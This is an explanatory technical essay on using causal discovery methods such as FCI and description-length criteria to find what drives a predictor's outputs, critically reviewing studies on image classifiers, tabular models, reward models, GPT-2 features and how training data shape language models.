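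This defence saves the postulate but makes it less useful to the school. A hidden common cause would also concentrate the regression coefficients where the features vary least, and Janzing and Schölkopf concede that their method can't distinguish a hidden common cause from overfitting. More records would reduce overfitting in an investigator's own regression. But if the grader overfitted when the vendor trained it, the overfitting is part of how the grader works, and logging more essays will not remove it. The school therefore can't treat this pattern of coefficients as a sign of a missing feature.

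Selecting features by code length does not depend on the postulate. Since the order is known, the school needs only a code for the grades given the features, and it doesn't matter whether that code shares information with a description of the pupils' writing.

### Verdicts by case

Every row of the table except the last gives the result for a large log. Both methods use the fact that the grade does not cause any of the features. The code-length search considers features in combination.

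| Case | True causes | FCI, assuming faithfulness | Shortest code for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length matters, and the log is complete and exact | Length | Length is a possible cause; errors are excluded | Length |
| Effects of length and errors cancel | Length and errors | Neither; reports a hidden common cause of errors and grade | Length and errors |
| Spelling and dictionary matter only in combination | Both | Neither | Both |
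| Length recorded twice | Length | Neither column | One column, chosen arbitrarily |
| Argument matters but is unrecorded; time and typing are logged | Argument | Length is not a cause; reports a hidden common cause | Length, time and typing |
| Argument matters but is unrecorded; only length is logged | Argument | Length is a possible cause | Length |
| Only length matters, but its record contains errors | Length | Length and errors are possible causes | Length and errors |
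| A cause with a partial correlation of 0.03, in 1,000 essays | That feature | Usually excluded | Usually excluded |

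## Experiments on the causes of a predictor's outputs

In 2020, Sani and colleagues proposed running FCI on a predictor's outputs and tried it on one simulated set of images and two real ones. Their networks take only pixels as input, so the researchers assume that a simpler function of human-readable features, plus noise, approximates what a network computes. The faithfulness assumption then applies to this approximation.

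### Simulated shapes

The correct answer is known only for the simulation. An image had a 38% chance of being labelled "yes" if it contained neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 78% with a circle alone, 88% with a vertical bar alone and 98% with both. Each combination makes up a quarter of the images, so the best possible classifier labels an image "yes" whenever it contains either shape, and is right 81.4% of the time. The network was right 81% of the time, so it had probably learned something close to this rule.

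The next table gives the share of "yes" answers from a network that follows the rule exactly.

| Shape | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Does it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| Circle | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| Horizontal bar | 67% | 83% | No |
| Rectangle | 76% | 73% | No |

Images with horizontal bars get fewer "yes" answers because the simulation puts these bars in a third of images with a vertical bar and in two thirds of the others. When circles were missing from the record, FCI correctly attributed the association between the rectangle and the output to a hidden common cause.

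However, the evidence for the hidden cause is fragile. Rectangles often appear with circles, which produce "yes" answers, and with horizontal bars, which go with "no" answers. These two associations nearly cancel, leaving a correlation of about 0.03 between rectangles and answers. With 5,000 images, a test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about four times in ten. FCI would then delete the edge between rectangle and output. The resulting graph would still correctly show that rectangles have no effect, but it would no longer show that a cause was missing. Among images without a vertical bar, the correlation is 0.11 and easy to detect, but FCI runs the unconditional test first and would already have deleted the edge. So even the simulation used to introduce the method comes close to violating faithfulness, and a single published graph can't show how often the method would succeed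 in repeated runs.

### Birds and chest X-rays

The first real data set was a public collection of bird photographs in which people had marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as eye colour and wing shape. Sani and colleagues sorted the species into nine groups, such as sparrows, and balanced the group sizes, which left 3,538 images. A network trained on 2,489 of them classified 86.6% of the test images correctly. The researchers also merged the 312 attributes into 26, because many combinations of the originals rarely or never occurred.

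They then drew 50 bootstrap samples, sampling the images with replacement, and ran FCI on each. For each attribute, they counted how often FCI returned an arrow or a partly directed edge (o→) into the network's output. Wing shape and wing pattern had the most stable links to the output, followed by tail shape. Throat colour was a weaker candidate, and most of the other attributes had no stable link.

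The second data set had 120 chest X-rays that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia and 119 from patients whose reports mentioned no findings. A network learned to tell the two groups apart with about 75% accuracy. The recorded features were seven findings that software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. Three findings were stable possible causes of the output over 100 bootstrap samples: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal density in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

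Sani and colleagues found these results reassuring because the features seem relevant to each task, though they say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. A feature's relevance to the task is weak evidence that the network responds to it. A feature that helps identify pneumonia will be correlated with the output of any network that detects pneumonia, whether or not the network responds to that feature.

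The choice of X-rays makes this problem worse. All the comparison images came from reports without findings, so each of the seven findings can occur only in a pneumonia image. A network that recognised pneumonia images by some quirk of the scanner would therefore also give outputs correlated with effusion. An o→ edge allows for such a hidden common cause, but the stability count combines these edges with full arrows, so a high count does not show that the network responds to the finding.

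Bootstrap samples show how much a result depends on which images happened to be in the data, but they don't expose errors that every sample repeats, such as those caused by a missing feature or by effects that cancel out. In the bird study, FCI apparently also ran on the images used to train the network. The network may have memorised the right answers for those images, in which case the graph would describe the birds more than the network's general behaviour.

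Missing edges are also uncertain when there are few images. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, notes that FCI's reliability depends strongly on the accuracy of its tests. With 239 images, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.18 or larger. There may be no stable edge from nodules to the output only because few patients had nodules.

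Sani and colleagues compared their graphs with two popular methods that query the network itself. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that count for or against the output. SHAP gives each pixel a share of the difference between the network's output for that image and its average output. Both methods mostly highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lungs. Neither could separate wing shape from wing pattern, because the two features are in the same part of the image.

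This comparison shows an advantage of using named features, but not that the graphs are right. LIME and SHAP explain single images in terms of pixels, which is a different task. *Causal SHAP* (2025) combines the two approaches by using the PC algorithm to learn how the input features affect one another and adjusting the SHAP scores accordingly. The discovered graph describes the inputs, while the link from inputs to output still comes from querying the predictor.

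### Estimating effects under a fixed assumption

Some researchers assume a causal graph instead of searching for one, and estimate how much each input affects the output. Chattopadhyay and co-authors did this in 2019 for neural networks whose weights were available. They assumed that inputs never affect one another and are correlated only because of common causes.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimated each input's effect on a predictor's output using only records of inputs and outputs. They treated each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment, and used six methods to reweight the records so that the other inputs were balanced across its values. This approach assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the input and the output. The assumption is reasonable when the record includes all of the predictor's inputs,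 since nothing else can influence the output.

Their first test used 1,000 simulated records with 12 features. In half the records, the first three features were close to 1 and the class label was 1. In the rest, they were close to −1 and the label was 0. The other nine features were noise. All six methods found that the first three features had significant effects on the network's output. Khademi and Honavar report that no other feature had an effect, but their table lists a p-value of 0.04 for the twelfth feature under four of the six methods. If the tests were independent, at least one of the nine irrelevant features would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance in about 37% of data sets.

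The result for the twelfth feature may not be a mistake. The simulation determined which features affect the true label, but a trained network may still have given some weight to noise. Changing the twelfth feature and running the network again would have shown whether the network used it. The record also cannot establish that the network uses all three of the other features. Their values rise and fall together, so a network that used only one of them could have produced almost the same outputs. The six methods agreed that the first feature matters, but their estimates of its effect ranged from 0.62 to 2.53.

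Khademi and Honavar also studied a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements. All six methods estimated the effect of age at between 15.2 and 16.8. For Jitter:RAP, a measure of irregular pitch, the estimates ranged from −4,804 to 23,826. Four of these were statistically significant, three negative and one positive. The data set also contains Jitter:DDP, which is by definition three times Jitter:RAP, so the record has almost no information about the separate effect of either. These duplicate features would have caused the same problem for a graph search.

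A third experiment, on handwritten digits, summarised each image in ten numbers, estimated which of them caused the classifier's answer, and set those numbers to zero. It then checked whether the reconstructed image still looked like the digit to a person. This tests whether the numbers matter for drawing the digit, not how the classifier responds. The ten numbers also leave out some of the image, so the assumption of no hidden common cause is no longer safe.

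### Graphs of outcomes instead of outputs

Two papers from 2026 also use FCI but leave the predictor's output out of the graph. In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) used the records of 891 *Titanic* passengers. They wanted to solve a problem with categorical features. If the table has one column for each port of embarkation, the columns always add up to 1, so the covariance matrix cannot be inverted and a standard independence test fails. Dropping one column solves this, but the choice of column may affect the graph. They therefore ran FCI twice, once without the first category of each feature and once without the last, and merged the two graphs.

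The merged graph had 17 features and 32 edges. Sex and ticket class led to survival, and the fare lay between class and survival. The merging rule, which Salgado and colleagues call majority voting, keeps any edge that appears in either run, so it does not remove errors that appear in only one. They also treat consistency between the runs as a sign of robustness. For a feature with two values, such as sex, the two columns differ only in sign, so agreement on the link between sex and survival was to be expected.

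The graph's target was whether a passenger survived. Salgado and colleagues also trained a decision tree and a random forest on the same data, with accuracies of 82% and 84%, and found that both relied most on sex, class and age. They take this agreement as support for the graph. But a model can ignore features that affect survival and use features that don't. Replacing the survival column with the random forest's predictions would have made the graph about the model. The true graph was not known for either survival or the model's predictions.

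The researchers also divided age and fare into ranges chosen to be as informative as possible about survival, then tested for dependence on survival in the same data. This makes false edges more likely, because the ranges were already fitted to chance patterns in that data.

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, extends the method by turning the merged graph into a set of arguments. Each feature value, such as "third class", is an argument. It supports another argument if the two are joined in the graph and positively correlated, and attacks it if they are joined and negatively correlated. A program then looks for sets of arguments that have no internal conflict, counter every attack from outside the set, and support or attack as many other arguments as possible.

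For the *Titanic*, one such set combined being male, travelling third class and paying a low fare with death. Another combined being female, travelling first class and paying a higher fare with survival. Both sets also included being younger than six and a half, so age could not explain the difference between them, although the decision tree and SHAP ranked age among the most important features. The second data set covered 768 women, some with diabetes. High glucose, insulin and body mass index supported a diabetes diagnosis, and low values supported the absence of diabetes.

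The graph determines which pairs of features enter the argument, but correlations determine what each feature supports. The method therefore still relies on correlations, although causal discovery was supposed to find the causes behind them. The methods in both papers also require that the outcome cause none of the features. This is certain for a predictor's output but less certain for diabetes, which can raise a person's glucose before anyone diagnoses it. Salgado and colleagues say that they performed no interventions and had no true graph for comparison, and they describe the explanations as hypotheses.

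### Language models

The difference between an outcome and a prediction of it also matters for reward models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which people care only about a reply's quality. A hidden variable affects both quality and length, and the reward model has only a noisy measure of quality. A regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. The paper calls this weight spurious, which is correct if the weight is read as a claim about human preferences. But adding words does raise the reward model's score, so an investigator looking for the causes of that score should include length. The simulation uses a linear model and no actual text.

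*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests a real reward model that its designers built to ignore length. When they grouped replies to mathematical problems by length, the average score hardly changed from one group to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Length and score are therefore nearly unrelated in those replies, but length could still affect the score if something else offsets its effect, as in the cancelling essay grader. The experiment by Reber and colleagues, who rewrote replies and scored them again, gives more direct evidence about causes.

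Research on why language models fail benchmarks has also varied the problems instead of using a causal discovery algorithm to infer a causal graph from the results. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave six reasoning models puzzles in which connected points must have different colours. They compared error rates across versions of the puzzle and read the models' written reasoning. The models often invented connections that were not in the prompt. These invented connections appeared to account for a significant fraction of every model's wrong answers and the vast majority of some models'.

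A third line of work looks for causal links between features inside a model. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, recorded the activations of GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a few active features out of many, to obtain 256 features, 13 of which were active for each question. They then fitted a graph to the 64 most common features with a method based on DAGMA. The graph for each benchmark had between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6% of the possible number.

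To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues compared the effect of zeroing a well-connected feature with that of zeroing a random one. The ratio averaged 5.65 for features chosen from the graph, 2.48 for features chosen by activation size, and 1.03 for random ones. But they made these changes in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2. In that model, a feature affects others only through the arrows the method drew, so features with many strong arrows score well even if the arrows are wrong. Random features often had no outgoing arrows, which made many ratios so large that the researchers capped them at 10.

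A more basic reason to doubt the arrows is that all the features came from the same layer, the twelfth. GPT-2 computes that layer from the one below, so no feature in it can cause another during the same pass. The features can still be related through common causes in earlier layers, and because the autoencoder allows only 13 of them to be active at a time. The method assumes no hidden common causes, so it has to represent these relations as arrows. FCI could at least have represented them as effects of something unrecorded.

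Meherab and colleagues list the linear model and the use of a single layer among the study's limitations, and warn against treating the graphs as complete explanations. They had GPT-2's weights, so they could have zeroed a feature in GPT-2 itself and measured what changed in later layers.

### Frugality and description length

None of these studies uses frugality or minimum description length to find the causes of a predictor's outputs. The graph of GPT-2's features comes closest, because its fitting method penalises arrows. But the penalty depends on the arrows' total strength rather than their number, and the graph leaves out the model's answers. The case for using simplicity to find the causes of a predictor's outputs therefore rests on theory, worked examples and tests with other kinds of data.

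The simulation of shapes would be a convenient place to start. Suppose again that the network outputs "yes" whenever an image contains a vertical bar or a circle, and that the record omits circles. A rough calculation shows that adding rectangles to a two-part code that already uses vertical bars saves about 23 bits over 5,000 images, because rectangles are more common in images with circles. Encoding the two extra probabilities takes about 12 bits. The shortest code would therefore wrongly keep rectangles as a cause in most data sets with more than about 2,400 images. FCI gives the better answer here whether or not it detects the weak correlation between rectangles and output.

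That is one case, and its designers chose it to illustrate hidden common causes. A fair comparison would need many simulated predictors, some with missing features and some with cancelling effects. It would also need to identify the actual causes of each trained network's outputs by testing the network, instead of taking them from the process that generated the labels.

### Editing inputs to check a graph

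Sani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true graph for their bird and X-ray images, and suggest checking such graphs by editing images. They mention two cases in which people had already learned about a classifier this way. In one, researchers gave a commercial network the same pictures of skin lesions with and without violet markings, and the markings changed how likely it was to call a lesion cancerous. In the other, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun", but the label became "monocular" after someone crudely recoloured the hand.

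In 2020, realistic edits of this kind were hard to produce automatically. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to edit photographs of celebrities, then ran a classifier that judged whether the person in each edited image was young. In an example with two people, adding glasses changed neither answer, while grey hair made the classifier call the man old.

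These edits test the classifier directly, but Bjøru and colleagues also needed a graph of how the features affect one another, since making someone older should also make grey hair more likely. They used a language model to choose the directions of the graph's arrows, and they required some features to be independent. The edits show only how the classifier responds to a face, so they could not check these choices about how the features affect one another.

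No study described here has both inferred a graph from a predictor's record and edited the inputs to test that graph, so there is no agreement rate for any of them.

Such a test would need careful edits. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of replies and then restored it, the rewards did not return to their original distribution, because the rewriting had also changed other features of the replies. Editing an X-ray could cause the same problem, for example if adding fluid also blurred the image.

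The score would also have to account for how much a graph leaves open. If changing a feature alters the output, that contradicts a graph in which the feature is not a cause. If no change to the feature alters the output, that contradicts an arrow from the feature to the output. An o→ edge allows the feature to be a cause or not, so neither result can contradict it. An algorithm that returned only o→ edges would never be contradicted, so an agreement rate would mean little without the share of features that the graph definitely marks as causes or non-causes.

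## Features of training data as causes

Suppose the school wants to know why its grader rewards length. Perhaps the vendor trained it on essays in which teachers had given the long ones higher marks. Logging more essays won't help, because the same grader scored them all. Unlike essay length, a property of the whole training set has only one value for each finished predictor. To find variation, an investigator has to look inside the training set, follow the predictor through training, or compare many predictors. Researchers, mostly working on language models, have used four units of comparison. One is the *checkpoint*, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training.

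| Unit | What is compared | What could confound it | Independence assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Answers about facts that the training data mention often or rarely | Fame, difficulty, related text | Learning one fact doesn't change answers about another |
| Training example | Passages before and after the model trains on them | Near-copies elsewhere in the data, general progress in training | Training on one passage doesn't help with another |
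| Checkpoint | One model at different stages | Learning rate, total amount of training | Changes at one stage don't depend on earlier stages |
| Model | Models with different training data | Size, design, developer | No two models share ancestors or data |

None of these independence assumptions is strictly true. Each checkpoint continues from the one before. All answers from one model come from the same weights, so testing it on ten thousand facts can show precisely how that model behaves, but not whether another training run would turn out the same way.

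### Separating frequency from fame

Language models tend to do better on facts that appear often in their training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports this pattern at six checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, and calls frequency a key determinant of recall. But this evidence is correlational, and the six checkpoints are not independent because they come from one model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes no causal claims about frequency, because testing them would require altering the data and repeating *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text.

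Fame is an obvious alternative explanation. Famous people appear in more text, and people who write questions may also ask easier ones about them, such as a president's country instead of a chemist's home town. If frequency matters too, the causal graph has four arrows:

fame → frequency → accuracy

fame → difficulty → accuracy

An invented example shows how the frequency of mentions can correlate with accuracy without affecting it. Suppose half of 1,000 people are famous, and the training data mention 90% of the famous people and 10% of the rest often. Three quarters of the questions about famous people are easy, compared with one quarter for the rest. The model correctly answers 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, regardless of how often the person is mentioned. Its accuracy is then 68% for often-mentioned people and 52% for less-mentioned people. But within each group, accuracy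 doesn't vary with frequency: it is 70% for famous people and 50% for the rest.

In this graph, recording either fame or difficulty is enough to remove the false effect, because conditioning on either closes the path from frequency through fame and difficulty to accuracy. But fame could also help the model in other ways, such as when text about a famous person's relatives lets it infer a birthplace that no sentence states. The record would then need a measure of fame itself that doesn't come from the training data. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a count of Wikipedia mentions would nearly duplicate the frequency column, while page views or a survey would add new information.

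Frequency also has to vary among equally famous people. In the example, only 50 famous people are rarely mentioned and 50 others are often mentioned. The estimated effect of frequency therefore has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and a real effect would need to be about 14 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 2,000 people.

If all four variables are in the record and the four-arrow graph is right, FCI can detect that frequency affects accuracy. Under faithfulness, the only independences are that frequency and difficulty are independent given fame, and that fame and accuracy are independent given frequency and difficulty. Frequency is therefore not a collider between fame and accuracy, so it causes at least one of them. If it causes fame, then fame must cause difficulty and difficulty must cause accuracy, so frequency causes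 accuracy in either case. But if fame also affects accuracy by another route, the second independence no longer holds, and FCI returns only frequency o→ accuracy, which allows for a hidden common cause.

Errors in counting mentions can also make fame look like a direct cause when it acts only through frequency, just as spelling looked like a direct cause when teachers estimated length by eye. *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of each person or thing instead of matching strings of text, and claims that this measures the frequency of facts more accurately. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) avoids the effects of fame by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people, which appear with different frequencies, but the results may not carry over to ordinary text.

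### Names that appear together

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how a more specific kind of frequency, how often two terms appear in the same sentence, affects 32 models that fill in blanks, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___". They suspected that a model might choose the place that appears most often with "Barack Obama", whatever the rest of the prompt says.

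They drew a causal graph themselves, after several rounds of discussion, and used it to decide what to adjust for. If a set of recorded variables Z closes every path that could confound X and Y, the effect of setting X is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z),

where do(X) means that an intervention sets X. Here X is whether a candidate answer is the one that most often appears with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that answer, and Z is the number of shared sentences, grouped into five bands. For each subject, they compared the most frequent companion with the runner-up. For the web browser Safari these were Apple, with 269 shared sentences, and Google, with 256. Comparing two answers for the same subject holds the subject's fame constant, though one answer may still be better known than the other.

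The word that appears most often with a subject in the training data is often also the correct answer. To separate the effect of frequency from that of correctness, Elazar and colleagues included prompts that changed the relation, such as "Safari was sold to ___". They estimated that BERT-base, a widely used model, was 18.5 percentage points more likely to give an answer if it was the word that appeared most often with the subject. The average over 25 retrained versions of BERT was 17.8 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. The estimate for their own version of RoBERTa, a related model, was 5.8 points.

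The 25 versions agree, so the estimate doesn't depend on the random start of training. But all 25 were trained on the same data, so their agreement can't rule out confounding in the text. Elazar and colleagues call the absence of hidden common causes a strong and untestable assumption, and they didn't calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the results, leaving that to later work.

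This study estimates effects in an assumed graph and doesn't search for one. But Elazar and colleagues add that an average effect near zero would let researchers delete an arrow, which is the same kind of reasoning as faithfulness. An average can be zero because effects cancel between groups of facts. Averaged over the 25 models, their estimates ranged from almost zero for a person's occupation to 57.7 points for a product's manufacturer, so the average over all relations hides large differences between them.

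Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested a related claim by retraining two sizes of OLMo 2. They chose facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint, then retrained it from an earlier checkpoint after replacing the documents in between that named both the subject and the answer. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation. Replacing every document that named either one stopped the model from learning the facts at all, though this changed between 17% and 44% of the documents. Moving documents that named both to earlier in training made the model learn some facts sooner. The model's learning of other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments.

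Documents with both names are therefore one cause of learning, and recent ones are not the only cause. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learns from two names appearing close together or from sentences that state the fact, because replacing a document removes both. This distinction motivated the 2022 study, which presented its results as evidence of shallow shortcuts. The experiment also doesn't test the 18.5-point estimate, because the retrained models predict the next word instead of filling in a blank.

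Retraining also has problems. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kandpal and co-authors that removed 30% of the training data before training a model from scratch. They warn that removing so much text can also change word frequencies and the mix of subjects. Even repeated runs on identical documents gave different results, which they attribute to how the work was divided among processors, so they repeated each of these runs five times.

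### Using the order of training

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a comparison in which chance had already done much of an experimenter's work. They asked how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict that same passage. Most language models see their training data in random order, so at any checkpoint it is a matter of chance which passages the model has already seen. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares two changes over the same period:

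effect = (change for passages used in training) − (change for held-out passages)

Suppose the average log-probability per word rises from −2.50 to −2.38 for a group of passages after the model trains on them, and from −2.52 to −2.45 for held-out passages. The first group improved by 0.12 and the second by 0.07, so the estimated effect of training on the passages is 0.05. The estimate compares only changes, so the two groups may start at different levels.

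The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without training on the first group (*parallel trends*), and that training on a passage has no effect before it happens (*no anticipation*). Random order makes parallel trends plausible. Near-copies of a passage could violate no anticipation, since the model may have learned most of the passage already, so Lesci and colleagues used a version of the data without duplicates. They estimate an effect without drawing or discovering a causal graph, so they don't need to assume faithfulness or prefer simple graphs.

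They applied the method to eight models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded how well the models predicted each of 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. The immediate effect was larger early in training. Much of it then faded, and the remainder levelled off after about 25,000 training steps. Larger models retained more, while the smallest retained nothing detectable. At the end of the first pass through the data, the remaining effect was strongest for the most recent passages.

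Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, explains why recent passages persist. Large early updates may overwrite what the model has just learned. This is plausible, but the learning rate followed a fixed schedule, so it varied with a passage's position in training. Separating the effects of position and learning rate would require runs with different schedules.

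Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured a similar effect by retraining. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in eight sets of four. The models in each set were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when Speck and Shepard varied one of the 256 rows of text in the batch. Two models in each set saw different prose passages, one saw random characters, and one saw the original text. Fifty steps later, in all eight sets, each model that had seen a prose passage predicted it better than the model that had seen the other passage, by about 0.04 nats (a unit of log-probability). By the end of training, they could no longer detect the difference. A small effect may have survived, because the smallest differences they could reliably have detected were 0.025 and 0.079 nats.

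This agrees with the fading that Lesci and colleagues found, but it doesn't test their estimator on the same model. Such a test would apply difference-in-differences to a training run and repeat the run without the passages. *DATE-LM* (2025) does something similar for data attribution methods, which rank training examples by their estimated influence on an answer. It plants false facts, such as Canada in place of Italy, removes the ten examples ranked highest for each name, and retrains. The retrained models repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods, rather than simpler baselines, had chosen which examples to remove.

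Randomizing the training order identifies the effect of seeing a passage, but not the effects of the passage's features. If a model remembered legal texts better than fiction, the cause could be the legal texts' vocabulary, their repetitiveness or similar documents elsewhere in the data. Attributing the difference to a recorded feature would raise the same problem as fame and frequency did.

### A graph discovered from many models

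Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat each model as one case. They use the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard. Unlike the two earlier studies, this one searches for a causal graph, but the graph's variables are capabilities inferred from the scores, not features of training data.

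Most models on the leaderboard are *fine-tuned*, meaning that somebody took an existing base model and trained it further. Because a base model influences all the capabilities of its descendants, Jin and colleagues treat it as a common cause and analyse each family separately. Their method then works roughly as follows:

1. In each family, find three statistically independent sources of variation in the scores. This works only if the sources are not normally distributed.
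2. Look for three capabilities that relate to the benchmarks in the same way in every family, with each capability equal to a weighted sum of earlier ones plus its own source.
3. Try the possible ways of matching sources across families, and keep the one that leaves the least dependence between sources.

Jin and colleagues studied more than 1,500 models from four families and found an order of capabilities that runs from general problem-solving through instruction-following to advanced mathematics. Their graph joins every pair of capabilities, so it implies no independence, and they could not have selected it by assuming faithfulness or frugality. They got the order by assuming linearity, independent sources and a shared structure. They chose the four families partly because leaving out a fifth family gave a better fit, and they restrict their causal conclusions to those four.

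They tested one arrow by fine-tuning base models directly on the instruction-following benchmark. If instruction-following helps with mathematics, both scores should rise.

| Base model | Instructions, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | 16%, 63% | 13%, 12% |

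Mathematics scores improved a little in the two Qwen models and not at all in Llama. This supports the causal link only for Qwen, but the Llama result does not clearly contradict Jin and colleagues, who had inferred a weaker link for that model. Published instruction-tuned versions improved more, from 29% to 55% for Qwen2.5-14B, but their developers may have changed much else besides instruction-following.

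Researchers also disagree about how many capabilities there are. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in data from 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that their statistical model fitted the data less well than social scientists usually accept, which Burnell and co-authors had expected with so few cases. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models. Jin and colleagues kept three components, although the largest alone explains 76% of the variation in their data. A causal arrow between two capabilities means little if another reasonable analysis would treat them as one.

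### Shared ancestors and tuned mixtures

Comparing models within a family removes the influence of the base model, but it can't show the effects of pretraining data, which every model in the family shares. For a question about pretraining data, 1,500 models from four base models provide at most four independent cases. There are perhaps fewer, because two of the base models are Llama models and two are Qwen models, and related models may share much of their data. Jin and colleagues also had to trace the models' ancestry themselves, because the base model listed on the leaderboard is usually a fine-tuned version of another model.

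Ignoring which models descend from which can add false arrows to a causal graph. Suppose one developer uses more computer code in pretraining and also has a better method for teaching mathematics. Hundreds of descendants of its models would then show a strong correlation between code in pretraining and mathematical ability, even if code had no effect. If each descendant were counted as a separate case, an independence test and a code-length score would both strongly support a link between the two. FCI could allow for a hidden common cause, but its tests also assume independent cases.

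Developers can also hide real effects by adjusting the mixture of training data. Suppose each extra percentage point of code lowers a writing score by 1, each extra point of literary prose raises it by 2, and developers add half a point of prose for every point of code to keep the score steady. The share of code and the writing score are then uncorrelated across models, even though more code lowers the score when the share of prose is fixed. FCI would make the same mistake as with the cancelling grader and report that neither share affects writing. These studies don't measure how common such balancing is, but developers ordinarily try to keep several skills at an acceptable level when they choose a mixture.

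A regression on both shares, or a program that considers them together, could recover the two effects if developers didn't all balance the shares exactly. Suppose the share of code has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the share of prose varies by 3 points around its usual level for a given amount of code, and other influences on the writing score have a standard deviation of 20. Detecting the effect of code would then take about 125 unrelated models. The record would also have to include everything else that affects both the mixture and the score, such as the developer's budget.

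Few records contain that many unrelated models. With 29 models, a correlation must be about 0.5 to have an 80% chance of being detected. With so few models, description length also no longer excludes irrelevant features better than a significance test. The threshold for keeping a feature is an estimated partial correlation of 0.33 under description length and about 0.36 under a test at the 5% level. If the record listed 20 irrelevant properties of the training data, either method would keep about one of them on average.

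Time order is also less useful across models than within one. A model's training data come before its answers, so the answers can't have influenced the data. But a developer who sees a poor mathematics score may add mathematics to the next model's data. Because successive models often share strengths and weaknesses, more mathematics in the data could then be correlated with lower scores, even if adding it always helps. To separate the effect of data on scores from the effect of earlier scores on data, the record would need to include each model's predecessor and the predecessor's scores.
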